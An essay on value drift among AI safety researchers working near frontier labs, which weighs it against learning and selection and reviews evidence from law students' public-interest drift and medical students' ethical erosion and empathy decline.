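# Value drift and the influence of senior figures in AI safety research

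## What value drift means and how it can be told from other changes

Value drift is the gradual weakening or replacement of a person's commitments in a way they would not have endorsed at the start. The term began in discussions of AI safety among rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, later applied it to themselves. They worry that someone who takes up a cause will, after some years among particular employers, friends and senior colleagues, care less about it, or care mainly about what the senior colleagues care about. This worry is awkward in AI safety research because many of the people who most fear advanced AI are employed by the companies building it.

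### The people concerned

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a typical path into the field, using a hypothetical computer science undergraduate. The student joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines cleverer than people), finds the online forums, decides to spend a career reducing the risks from AI, and takes a job at a technology company building large language models. Ahmed and colleagues trace the community back to the early 2000s and find its members throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. The community is still small, with roughly 1,100 full-time staff at dedicated safety organisations in 2025, though that figure leaves out many academics.

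Much AI safety research has moved out of universities. Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the shift towards non-profits, such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities could not match the labs' computing power or the non-profits' speed. Donors with ties to effective altruism supply a large part of the non-profits' money. The most prominent donor, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), had by then put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. Friendships, shared houses and marriages connect people at the labs, the non-profits and the funders.

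Some of these people no longer call themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say simply that they work on AI safety.

### Drift and the changes that resemble it

A person may drop a movement's label because she no longer cares much about helping others. She may also care as much as before but have concluded that AI matters so much that the wider movement is a distraction, or she may have found that political allies distrust the name. Only the loss of concern would be value drift, and an observer who knows only that she dropped the label cannot tell which of these happened.

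Writers define value drift differently. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value drift* covers any change in the values of an individual or a community, including desirable changes. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, uses the term only for people becoming less motivated to do altruistic things, and does not count a move from one cause to another. Marisa Jurczyk (2020), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Value Drift in EA*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis based on eighteen interviews, separates abstract values, such as reducing suffering, from concrete ones, such as work on a particular cause. This distinction is useful for AI safety because a researcher can still want to prevent a catastrophe but change her view on whether a frontier lab is a good place to work on that.

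**Lifestyle drift** is a change in what a person does that is caused by circumstances, not by a change in values. Jurczyk takes the term from Darius Meissner, another writer on the forum. The distinction matters because most of the available data are about behaviour. Denise Melchin criticised Savoie's figures for this reason, since someone who moves to a city with no local group and then contributes less may value the work as highly as ever. After Melchin had a baby, people who had known her for years assumed that she no longer cared about having a high impact. She suspected that this assumption could be self-fulfilling, because news of opportunities travels informally in the movement.

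Savoie accepted the distinction and proposed the terms "value change" and "action change", expecting changed values to lead to changed actions over time. Melchin thought people usually change their actions first and then derive their values from what they do. If she is right, lifestyle drift is often an early stage of value drift, and the two will be hard to distinguish after a few years.

**A change of mind on good evidence** revises a belief about the facts but keeps the same aim, for reasons the person's earlier self would have considered valid. For example, a researcher who doubts that a certain training method can make models safer might switch to it after seeing it work in repeated experiments. Her earlier self would have agreed that such experiments should count. She might instead reach the same conclusion after three years of lunches with people who hold it, and be unable to reconstruct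 the argument. The two cases differ in how she reached the conclusion, which may well be true in both.

**Selection** is a change in a group's average views caused by people joining or leaving, without anyone changing their mind. It happens only to groups, which makes it easy to overlook when the evidence is impressions such as "the lab feels different now".

One objection to the term "drift" is that it suggests decay, and so presumes that the earlier values were better, which they may not have been. Jurczyk assumes for her research that keeping people aligned with the movement's values is preferable, but says she is highly uncertain about this. People who joined effective altruism at twenty had also moved away from some earlier set of values, and few members would call that drift.

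The usual reply is that one can measure a departure without judging it. If a researcher says in 2022 how much pay she would give up to work on safety, and gives a different figure in 2026, the difference is a fact whichever figure was wiser. The condition about endorsement also concerns a fact about the earlier person, who could write down in advance which changes she would accept and by what process. This reply works for measurement but less well for choosing what to measure, since anyone who counts only movements away from altruism has already decided which departures matter. People can also be wrong about what they would accept. A student may reject a conclusion that she would find sound after following the argument. It therefore seems better to ask whether the earlier person would have endorsed the way the change came about than whether she would have liked the result.

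### How a senior person can change a junior one

*Teaching* is the most respectable of the four main routes. A mentor explains an argument, proposes a problem, shows how to run an experiment, and mentions which papers are not worth reading. The junior researcher can check much of this. She has learned something if she can later defend the view against a capable critic. If her view rests only on the mentor's standing, she is showing deference, which means holding a belief mainly because a trusted person holds it.

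*The wish to belong* can influence people without an argument or a threat. It drives much of socialisation, the process by which newcomers take on a group's norms, habits and beliefs. It can sustain a commitment as well as weaken it. Fifteen of Jurczyk's eighteen interviewees said that losing their connection with the community in some way would cause them to stop being effective altruists, which suggests that much of their commitment depended on the people around them. In a different group, the same dependence could work against their original aim.

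People who feel this pull inside a lab disagree about how strong it is. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, and explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. Readers asked whether company shares would bias him. An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that they did not notice the money affecting their judgement when they argued inside the company for commercially costly steps. Another commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that sways them, so failing to notice the money proves little. The employee granted the risk, but maintained that shares accounted for a tiny part of the pressure on their judgement, and named other sources: the social environment, a stable high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of being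 in the know. The commenter's objection is fair and also applies to this ranking of pressures, so although such testimony is good evidence that a pressure exists, it is poor evidence of how strong the pressure is.

*Control over jobs and money* can change what a junior researcher does without changing her beliefs. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications shaped which projects people would take on, since nobody wants to spend time on work that may never be cleared for publication. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is a critic of this enthusiasm, and even if he is right, students may simply have gone where the supervisors and grants were, without changing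 their minds about what was important.

*Choosing whom to admit* changes a group by changing who is in it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". This is a sensible way to save time, but it also means that who gets in depends partly on whom the selectors already know. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research conduct, cites the study by Ahmed and colleagues on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and treats intellectual monoculture as a risk to guard against. If a senior researcher admits only people who already agree, the group will agree without anyone having been persuaded, but from outside this looks the same as successful persuasion.

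### Motivated reasoning and cognitive dissonance

Socialisation and money put outside pressure on people, and two psychological processes help explain how that pressure could lead to a sincere change of belief.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence less critically when it favours a conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gives the example of people who want to believe they will do well academically and so may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They feel objective because each memory they recall is genuine. Kunda mainly argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In AI safety this is probably a weak constraint, since informed people can make a serious case both for and against working at a frontier lab.

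The bias can run in either direction. Transformer quotes researchers who suspect that people worried about AI tend to over-interpret experiments as signs of "rogue" behaviour. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people showed less of several common biases when they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference.

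Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which a person can relieve by changing either the behaviour or the belief. The standard example is a smoker who knows that smoking is harmful and can either quit or find reasons to doubt the harm. Similarly, a researcher who joins a company she considers reckless can resign or come to think the company less reckless, and changing her opinion is easier. Melchin remarked that values follow actions, and cognitive dissonance would explain how.

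Neither process is easy to prove in a given case. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s argued that, in every supposed instance of motivated reasoning, people drew flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Similarly, a researcher who joins a lab and then defends it may have thought well of it all along.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

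Suppose an organisation has 100 researchers, of whom 60 are strongly committed to safety and 40 weakly. The strongly committed share could fall to 40% over some years in at least three ways. Twenty strongly committed people could leave and 20 weakly committed people replace them, without anyone changing their mind. Twenty people could lose their commitment and stay. Or 20 people could lose their commitment and then resign, and weakly committed newcomers could take their places.

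| What happened | Committed share of the whole group | Committed share of those present both times | State of the 20 who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 60% → 40% | 50% → 50% | Still committed |
| Change of mind, nobody leaves | 60% → 40% | 60% → 40% | Nobody left |
| Change of mind, then resignation | 60% → 40% | 50% → 50% | No longer committed |

Surveying the whole organisation once at each date cannot distinguish these histories. Surveying the same people at both dates reveals the case in which 20 people changed their minds and stayed. It cannot separate pure selection from change followed by resignation, because the 80 who remained look identical in both cases. Separating those two requires finding out whether the people who left had changed their minds first. The same test applies to law students, doctors, weapons scientists and AI researchers.

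Detecting value drift requires a record of a person's values from before the change, because memory and self-assessment are weak substitutes. Jurczyk's interviewees tended to think value drift was more likely in the movement at large than in themselves, and Savoie found that most of the people he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

A *comparison group* helps separate an organisation's influence from other causes of change. Suppose 20 of the 100 researchers did change their minds, but the committed share among similar researchers who worked elsewhere also fell over the same years, from 60% to 50%. Age, family life or news about AI might explain that ten-point fall, so the organisation's influence could account for at most ten points. The true figure may be lower still, because people choose their employers, and those who chose this one may have been readier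 to change. Randomly assigning researchers to workplaces or mentors would remove this doubt, but it is rarely done.

The comparison also helps with the hardest distinction, between erosion and learning. If researchers who saw the same evidence but had no job or friendships at stake moved to the same view, learning is the more likely explanation. If only those with something to gain moved, it is reasonable to suspect erosion, though employees may have seen evidence that outsiders lacked.

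People who have left effective altruism are the hardest to reach. Jurczyk asked her interviewees to refer others who had withdrawn from the movement or quit. Two of the people they referred agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved.

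## Law students who plan public-interest careers and join corporate firms

Detecting value drift requires records like those from American law schools, where researchers asked students about their plans on arrival and followed them to graduation or beyond. Many students arrive hoping to practise public-interest law, which broadly means acting for people and causes that the legal system has served badly, usually from a legal aid office, a public defender's office or a non-profit. A large share of them join private firms instead, which scholars call "public interest drift".

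### What the surveys measured

The largest reported drop comes from Robert Granfield's study of Harvard in the 1980s. *From Idealists to Hired Guns* (Bliss, 2018) reports that 70% of Granfield's incoming students preferred public-interest careers, but by third year only 2% planned to take such jobs. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) instead describes the 2% as the share of interested students who preferred legal aid in particular. If this is right, part of the drop comes from comparing a broad field with one kind of job in it. Robert Stover's figures from the University of Denver in the late 1970s show a smaller drop but are easier to interpret, because he compared students' hopes in both years. The share hoping to work in public-interest law fell from 33% in first year to about 17% in third year.

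Erlanger and colleagues asked law students entering the University of Wisconsin in 1973 about their career hopes before their first class, then asked about their actual careers in 1985. Over half had originally mentioned some kind of reform work, such as poverty law or environmental protection. Only 13% of the 128 whose first job is known began in legal aid, public defence or a non-profit.

This comparison exaggerates the drift. The first questionnaire asked students what job they would like five years after graduating, not straight away, and those who mentioned reform work often listed conventional jobs too. Only 31 students listed almost nothing but reform work. Eight of them took one of the three kinds of job, and only three joined a firm with ten or more lawyers. Most of the others went to smaller firms, government or solo practice, so students who did not go into legal aid usually did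 not join corporate firms either. Public-interest vacancies were also scarce, which limited how many students could take such jobs.

The State Bar of California's *Public Interest Drift* reports a 2019 survey of 1,856 students at California law schools. Of the 416 who said they had started out planning to do public-interest work, 49% had changed their plans, rising to 57% among those in their third year or later. The students reported their original plans from memory, which is a serious weakness. Some students also moved toward public-interest work. Among all students in their third year or later, 22% recalled starting with public-interest plans and 13% held such plans when surveyed. If 57% of the first group had changed their plans, only about 9.5% of these students had kept them, so roughly another 3.5% must have started with different plans.

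### Debt and salary

Students usually blame debt. In California, 71% of those who had drifted said their loans meant they needed to earn more than public-interest jobs pay. Comparisons between students who owe different amounts mostly don't support this. Among Wisconsin students interested in public-interest work, the ten who expected the largest debts were the least likely to take public-interest jobs, but the eleven who expected the next largest were the most likely. McGill used data from both schools and individual students in *Educational Debt and Law Student Failure to Enter Public Service Careers* (2006) and concluded that debt did not draw students to firms.

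Chambers (2009), in *The Effects of Educational Debts*, found little sign that debt had led Michigan graduates of 1976 to 2001 to abandon public-service plans during law school. But among those who still had such plans at graduation, debt probably caused a significant number to take better-paid jobs first, which would be lifestyle drift. Chambers warned against applying these findings to later graduates, who borrowed far more.

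More recent evidence on debt conflicts. The State Bar of California estimated that a student with no law school debt had a 39% chance of drifting, against 49% for a student owing $125,000, with other measured factors held equal. Even if debt caused that whole difference, most of the drift would remain unexplained. The estimate may also overstate the effect of debt, since students who already expect a corporate salary may borrow more freely. *A Faustian bargain* (Boutcher, Houle and colleagues, 2023) had a better test, because the new law school at the University of California, Irvine had cut tuition for its early students. The study found little to no evidence that debt kept graduates out of government and public-interest jobs, or affected their career aspirations five years later.

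Field (2006), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, analysed a New York University lottery that separated the effect of being in debt from the effect of the money involved. With tuition of $45,000 over three years, for example, a student who lost the lottery borrowed the whole amount, and the school repaid the loan over ten years if the graduate did public-interest work. A winner received $30,000 as a grant and borrowed $15,000, which the school would repay on the same condition. If the winner joined a firm, the grant became a loan. Winners and losers were therefore equally well off financially in either career, but winners who chose public-interest work spent years owing less than losers who did the same.

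In the two classes where the lottery could not have affected who enrolled, winners were 36–45% more likely than losers to take a first job in public-interest law (which here includes government). Students apparently disliked owing money even when someone else was going to repay it. This is the strongest evidence that debt matters, but it concerns the form of financial aid and does not show that larger debts cause more drift. The result may differ from Irvine's because a New York winner who joined a firm took on a new debt, whereas a plain tuition cut carries no such penalty.

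Field's data also show a clear selection effect. In the other classes, applicants knew the lottery result before deciding whether to enrol, and winners were nearly twice as likely to do so. Winners in those classes were also more likely to become judges' clerks after graduating. The difference did not appear in classes where the lottery had not affected enrolment, so Field concluded that the grants had attracted people inclined towards clerkships and had not changed anyone's plans.

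Salary is separate from debt, because even a student who owes nothing can earn far more at a firm. McGill found that students were more likely to choose firms when the gap between the firm salaries open to them and public-interest pay was larger. The effect was significant but too small to explain the scale of the drift. McGill also pointed to the prestige of large firms and to a shortage of public-interest jobs, especially for students outside the elite schools.

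### Classroom training and overstated idealism

Money explains the change in career plans only partly, so many scholars turned to the first-year classroom. Professors teach mainly by questioning students about decided cases, and expect them to set aside moral and political reactions and argue from legal doctrine. Duncan Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, argued in the early 1980s that this made left-wing students passive and taught them to accept the profession's hierarchy. Later writers described students shifting from caring about justice to treating law as a game in which a lawyer fights hard for whichever client is paying. If this is right, professors are the senior figures who change students' values, and they do so by teaching a method of reasoning, without recommending corporate work.

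Sceptics doubt that these students had much idealism to lose. Todd Berger has suggested that students who mainly want money claim altruistic motives when they arrive, because altruism sounds better and seems to help in applications. On this view, the first survey overstated students' idealism, and their values did not drift.

The Wisconsin data give the sceptics limited support. Among students who had expressed an interest in reform work, 35% of those who had joined a demonstration at college took a public-interest job, compared with none of the 23 who had engaged in only conventional political activity or none at all. Past action predicted students' first jobs better than the strength of their stated preference. The numbers are small, but a stated preference appears to be a poor measure of commitment, whether or not the student is sincere.

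### Bliss's five-year study

Multiple-choice surveys cannot show how firmly a student holds a preference, or when the student gives it up. John Bliss therefore followed three intakes at an elite law school with a strong public-interest reputation, and conducted 153 interviews with 66 students between 2008 and 2014. He began the interviews by asking what had brought the student to law school. He also observed careers events and the programme of job interviews that firms held at a hotel near campus.

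Nineteen students planned public-interest careers in both their first and second years, and 21 planned to join large firms in both. Another 18 said in first year that they preferred public-interest work but had accepted internships at large firms by second year. No student chose to switch from large firms to public-interest work. Three of the 18 ended up in public-interest work, but only after firms postponed or withdrew their offers.

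Bliss also used identity mapping, in which students placed the role of lawyer among the other parts of their identity. In first year, the students who later drifted tended to put the lawyer role at the centre, overlapping with their politics, race and gender. A year later they often put it at the edge.

Most students who arrived preferring public-interest work were sincere but vague. They admitted their doubts to Bliss but hid them from almost everyone at the school. Many belonged to cliques of three to seven friends who defined themselves against "corporate" classmates and treated showing interest in a firm as taboo. When one student confessed to being tempted, a friend assured him that he was not that kind of person.

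Senior lawyers added to the pressure on students to commit to public-interest work. At the twelve public-interest careers events that Bliss attended, speakers often urged students to make social justice central to who they were, and some warned that an internship at a large firm would look bad to public-interest employers. The speakers were potential employers, so students had a practical reason to sound certain about their career plans.

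At the end of the first-year summer, students had to decide whether to apply to the large firms. Their opinions had barely changed. Most had spent the summer with a public-interest organisation or in government, most of these had found the work appealing, and students still tended to think badly of corporate law. But the large firms filled their internships for the following summer at the start of second year, and an internship usually led to a permanent job. Public-interest employers generally hired in third year or later, often through competitive fellowships that lasted a year or two and did not guarantee a job afterwards.

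A student who did not apply to firms gave up a likely job for the chance of a public-interest job more than a year later. One student compared his chances of getting a desirable non-profit job to his chances of becoming a major-league baseball player. Applying to firms was easy and did not commit students to accepting an offer, so they described it as a way to keep an option open. Nearly all of those who drifted from their public-interest plans accepted the offers they received.

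Students' views began to shift during the job interviews. Those who had expected "soulless" conservatives met friendly people, some of whom shared their politics. One student talked to a young lawyer who sat on the board of a well-known non-profit, and said afterwards that she could see "how the change happens". The lawyer had influenced her simply by being likeable and having made the same choice.

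Students also had to explain repeatedly why they wanted to work at a firm, which meant revising their account of why they had come to law school. One claimed an interest in litigation because he thought firms would like it, and found that "because I was saying it so much I started to believe it". Bliss explains this with self-perception theory, which holds that people who are unsure of their attitudes infer them from their behaviour, as an observer would, so students with vague commitments would be especially open to the effect. Denise Melchin describes the same process when she suggests that people derive their values from their actions. It cannot have affected all students equally, since some remembered the interviews as small talk about college football.

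In the spring of their second year, after accepting jobs at corporate firms, many students called themselves sellouts. They said they would leave after a few years, once they had paid off their loans. One defended his choice by saying that even corporate clients deserve a lawyer, then added that this was probably just a justification. These students had only partly relieved their cognitive dissonance. Many dealt with the rest by treating the job as a temporary role that had little to do with who they were, which fits the change in their identity maps.

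Standards can evidently loosen even among students who do not join firms. Several students reported that about half of their friend group had accepted jobs at firms, and those who had not became less willing to condemn firms, largely to preserve the friendships. One student who had called firm-bound students sellouts in her first year said in her second that her friends had legitimate reasons and that she could not judge them.

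### Why Bliss rejects a first-year conversion

Bliss found that students' commitment to public-interest work was weaker at the start of law school than they told their friends, and that they still strongly disliked firms when they applied to them. First year influenced them only slightly, if at all, contrary to the usual account in which it turns committed public-interest students into committed corporate lawyers. The ABA Journal's *Students have been redirecting their career intentions during law school* reports that 42% of the 2021 graduates surveyed had changed their goals, and that 46% of those had done so during or just after second year. This fits the timing Bliss found, though the survey covers career changes of every kind and relies on memory.

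Bliss also rejects the sceptics' view that students invented their idealism. Some were in real distress over whether to apply to firms, which would be odd if they had wanted corporate jobs all along. Most of the 18 seem to have changed their actions first and their values later and less completely. It is uncertain whether their values eventually changed to match, because the study contains little about their later careers. In a national study that Bliss cites, 7.2% of lawyers who were at the largest firms two to three years after graduating had moved to public-interest work by their twelfth year. That is a low rate for people who promise to return, but many lawyers in the sample never planned public-interest careers.

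Stover had described students at Denver as adjusting more comfortably, easing their guilt by quickly accepting unflattering ideas about public-interest practice and flattering ones about conventional practice. Bliss's students, by contrast, distrusted their own excuses. In The Practice's *Drifting Law Students* (2018), a summary of the research, Bliss suggests three possible reasons for the difference: Stover relied mainly on surveys, the studies were thirty years apart, and the schools were different. Multiple-choice answers may well hide ambivalence that comes out in a long conversation.

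Eighteen people at one elite school are a narrow basis for general claims. Large firms competed for these students, which does not happen at most law schools, and the recession made non-profit jobs look especially risky. Bliss did not study first-year teaching directly, and that teaching may have prepared students for what happened in the interviews.

The study also describes the drift better than it explains who drifts. Bliss could not clearly distinguish the first-year experiences of students who later joined firms from those of students who stayed on the public-interest path, many of whom also described their decision as rushed and close. Early recruitment is a plausible cause because students described its pull, but all the students in the study faced the same timetable. Rehearsing interview answers is also a plausible cause, but the study had no comparable group who received offers without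 interviewing.

### Proposed remedies

Bliss proposes delaying the firms' recruitment by a semester, so that students could try specialist courses and legal clinics first and compare both kinds of employer at the same time. Some schools and firms had discussed the idea by 2018, but it had gained little momentum. Harvard's "April 1 policy" partly serves the same purpose. A student who had planned to use the firms' programme as a safety net wrote in the Harvard Law Record, a student newspaper, that the policy lets students hold a firm's offer open until the following spring while they apply for public-interest jobs. The policy removes some of the risk of waiting, but students still go through the interviews that Bliss thinks change them.

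Another proposal is to teach first-year students about legal careers before recruiters do. Irvine and Indiana University both introduced such courses. Irvine's students reported feeling better prepared than average for their job search, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether fewer of them drifted. In 2018, Victor Quintanilla at Indiana was comparing students who were taught about professional identity with similar students who were not. Bliss and the psychologist Howard Gardner were running a separate trial of the same kind. Neither trial had produced results yet.

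There is more evidence for the effect of work experience. In the State Bar of California's analysis, students who had interned at a public-interest organisation had a 27% chance of drifting, compared with 61% for those who had not. The State Bar acknowledges that the more committed students may have been the ones who sought internships. Bliss's findings are also a reason for caution, because most of the students who drifted had done this kind of work in their first summer and still applied to firms. Albiston, Cummings and Abel (2021), in *Making Public Interest Lawyers in a Time of Crisis*, tried to separate what students bring to law school from what they gain there, using a decade of graduates from six California schools. They concluded that externships, summer jobs and extracurricular activities help people stay in public-interest work over a whole career.

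It is hard to say how freely students should voice doubts about public-interest careers. Granfield and Stover both found that a close community of like-minded students helped members keep their commitments. Among interested students in Wisconsin, 39% of those who joined a social action programme took a public-interest job, compared with 16% of those who did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. Bliss agrees that such communities are perhaps the best protection against drift, but found that they also made it difficult to discuss firms honestly. Bliss therefore wants schools to give students a place to think through their doubts. Discussing doubts openly might lead some students to choose a firm sooner, and no study has yet measured whether it would help the others keep to their public-interest plans.

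## Medical students and the example set by senior doctors

Bliss's law students met senior lawyers mostly at careers events and job interviews. Medical students work under senior doctors for years, so they offer a better test of what a superior's example can do. A traditional American medical course consists of two years of basic science followed by two years of clinical training in hospitals and clinics. In the clinical years, students work as "clerks" and rotate through departments such as surgery and paediatrics. In each, they join a team of residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) under a more senior physician. Clerks learn the job by watching these doctors, who also grade them.

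### The hidden curriculum

By the early 1990s many doctors and members of the public wanted medical schools to teach more ethics. In *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*, Hafferty and Franks (1994) doubted that extra classes would achieve much by themselves. They argued that what kind of doctor a student becomes depends mainly on a "hidden curriculum" outside formal teaching, through which students learn "the values, attitudes, beliefs, and related behaviors deemed important within medicine" (quoted in *Flipping the hidden curriculum to transform pain education and culture*). They saw all of medical education as moral training, of which ethics classes were a small part.

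For example, a lecturer may tell students to respect every patient, and a surgeon they admire may then mock a patient in the corridor. Students may learn from the surgeon that mockery is acceptable, even though nobody planned to teach this and no exam covers it, because they can see how successful doctors behave. The term also covers what students pick up from the way a hospital runs. If the schedule allows ten minutes per patient, they learn to treat listening as something to do only when there is time to spare.

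Senior doctors can also set a good example. *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism*, a position paper from the American College of Physicians (Lehmann, 2018), notes that good role models may reinforce the values the profession wants to pass on, while bad ones contradict what students hear in class.

### What students in Pennsylvania had done and seen

For *Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion?* (1994), Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis mailed an anonymous questionnaire in 1992–93 to the 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania medical schools, and 665 (36%) replied.

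Of the students who replied, 58% had done something they believed was unethical and 52% had misled a patient. Ninety-eight percent had heard doctors speak about patients in derogatory terms. Sixty-one percent had seen other members of the medical team do something they considered unethical, and just over half of these students felt like accomplices. Sixty-two percent believed that at least some of their ethical principles had been eroded or lost.

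In the survey, students who had witnessed unethical behaviour had 37% higher odds of having acted improperly for fear of a poor evaluation, and 45% higher odds of having done so to fit in with the team. Students who had acted improperly out of fear had 2.25 times the odds of reporting that their principles had eroded, and those who had done so to fit in had 1.78 times the odds.

Feudtner and colleagues describe these students as twice as likely to report erosion. That overstates the difference, because when an outcome is common, the odds ratio is well above the ratio of the two rates. If 55% of the students who had never acted out of fear reported erosion, an odds ratio of 2.25 would mean that about 73% of the others did, a rate one third higher.

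Because the response rate was low, the true share of students who felt that their principles had eroded is uncertain. It would be 22% if none of the students who didn't respond felt this way, and 86% if all of them did.

It is less clear that the seniors' example caused the erosion. The survey took place only once, so the reports of erosion rely on memory. A student who has cut corners may also be quicker to notice or remember others doing so. 67% had felt bad or guilty about something they had done as clerks, which suggests that many still held the standard they had broken and, like the law students who called themselves sellouts, had changed their conduct more than their values.

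*The loss of student idealism in the 3rd-year clinical clerkships* compares students' answers to a questionnaire before their third-year rotations and after a 16-week clerkship in medicine and surgery. Feudtner and colleagues had no such earlier record. Of the 96 students, 88 responded both times, and they had become less idealistic about elderly patients and patients with chronic pain. Sixteen weeks is too short for age or family life to explain much of this change. Senior doctors' example may have contributed, since *Flipping the hidden curriculum* describes a Canadian study in which students saw doctors treat patients in pain as a "nuisance". But the students had also just started dealing with such patients, and might have become discouraged under any supervisor.

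### The dispute over falling empathy

Most later research has focused on empathy, which in this field mainly means understanding a patient's experience and being able to convey that understanding. The usual measure is the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, on which students rate their agreement with each of 20 statements from 1 to 7, giving a total between 20 and 140. *The Devil Is in the Third Year* (Hojat and colleagues, 2009) followed students through medical school and found that their empathy declined. Hojat told American Medical News (2012) that the fall was particularly noticeable in the third year, and called it "a warning signal".

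Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons*, reviewed 18 studies, including that one. Nine of the eleven studies of medical students found a significant fall in empathy, including all three that followed the same students over time. All seven studies of residents found one too. They identified distress as a key cause and attributed it partly to superiors who belittled, humiliated or harassed trainees. They also listed poor role models as a possible cause.

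The evidence for blaming senior doctors is weaker than this suggests. Several studies measured distress and found it linked to lower empathy, but the idea that superiors played a role came mostly from the researchers' discussions of why trainees were distressed. Neumann and colleagues say the evidence is too weak to establish causes. *Missed opportunities in the way medical schools evaluate the ethical domain* nevertheless reports that most experts attribute falling empathy and ethical erosion to the hidden curriculum.

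Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010), in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, questioned whether empathy falls much during medical training. They re-examined eleven studies published between 2000 and 2008. They argued that adding up 20 or 30 ratings makes a small difference look large, so they converted total scores back into average ratings per statement. The average fell by about 0.2 points between the first and last years of training, on scales of five, seven or nine points. The largest fall was 0.5 points, and one study found a rise of 0.1.

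Averaging can also make a difference look smaller than it is. On the Jefferson scale, 0.2 points per statement comes to 4 points in total. The standard deviation, which measures how much students differ from one another, is about 12 points, so the fall is about a third of a standard deviation, a small but not negligible effect. Neither way of scoring shows whether patients would notice it.

Colliver and colleagues' second objection was about who answered the surveys. In the four studies that gave response rates by year, the rate dropped by an average of 26 percentage points between the first and last years of training. The apparent fall could therefore be due to a change in who responded. Suppose 80 students in a class of 100 answer at the start and 54 of them answer at the end, and nobody's score changes. For the average to appear to fall by 0.2 points, the 26 who stopped answering must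 have scored about 0.4 points above the original average. That is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation on the Jefferson scale. This could happen, but Colliver and colleagues acknowledge that burned-out students might just as well be the ones who stop answering, in which case the surveys would understate the fall.

Their third and most serious objection is that all these studies relied on students' ratings of themselves, although patients are better placed to judge whether a doctor is empathetic. A student who feels unprepared for new responsibilities might mistake that feeling for a loss of empathy. In a 2010 study by Chen and colleagues, third-year students rated their own empathy lower than second-years did, but observers who watched both groups in a practical exam rated the third-years higher. Neumann and colleagues reply that students in an exam know what behaviour the examiners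 want. They also cite two studies in which Jefferson scores rose and fell in line with ratings by senior staff or patients.

### What later studies found

Later reviews have found less agreement than Neumann and colleagues did. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy* (Andersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) covered 30 studies published from 2010 to 2019. Fourteen found lower empathy among students further into the course, and the other 16 found higher, unchanged or mixed levels. Most of the 30 compared different students in different years of the course at a single point in time.

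Studies that follow the same students over time are more informative, and up to 2019 they mostly supported Hojat. *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 13 such studies found a fall in empathy, two found no change and one found a rise.

More recent studies are less gloomy. In *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?*, the average Jefferson empathy score of 336 students rose from 112.8 in second year to 115.6 in fifth year, an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* (2023), Herber-Valdez, Blow and colleagues tracked 493 students in six successive classes at a medical school in El Paso, Texas, where students meet patients from the first week. No class scored significantly lower at graduation than on arrival.

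Li and colleagues' own study, of 104 students at Fudan University in Shanghai, found that fifth-year students scored 11.6 points lower than first-year students of the same age. But students get older during the course, and older students scored higher in the same analysis. Compared with students aged 19 or under, those aged 20 to 22 scored 5.7 points higher and those aged 23 to 25 scored 12.3 points higher. By these estimates, a student who started at 18 and reached fifth year at 22 would have dropped about 6 points, and one who was already 23 by fifth year would hardly have changed.

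The decline also seems fairly specific. The Fudan students' scores on a questionnaire about empathy in everyday life stayed level. In a Chicago study reported in UChicago News' *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school*, students improved on a different empathy questionnaire, in contrast to their Jefferson results, and became more sensitive to facial expressions of pain. If medical training made people less caring in general, these other measures should have fallen too. It is more likely that students change how they see themselves as doctors, much as Bliss's law students came to see being a lawyer as a peripheral part of their identity.

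A few studies compared medical students with students of other subjects. Andersen and colleagues include a Belgian study of 1,353 medical students and 249 commerce students. Empathy was lower among medical students further into the course, but medical students overall still scored higher than the commerce students. Neumann and colleagues describe a survey at German and Swiss universities that tested moral judgement, meaning the ability to make decisions based on one's own principles and act on them. Moral judgement improved considerably among psychology and economics students over their studies but got worse among medical students.

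Together, the later studies support Hojat and Neumann's claim that students' ratings of their own clinical empathy often fall during training. They also support Colliver's claims that the fall is usually modest and that little is known about its effect on patients. The fall is avoidable, since it is absent at some schools. Herber-Valdez and colleagues note that it appears mainly in American studies, while many schools elsewhere report no change or a rise.

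### Idealism that comes back

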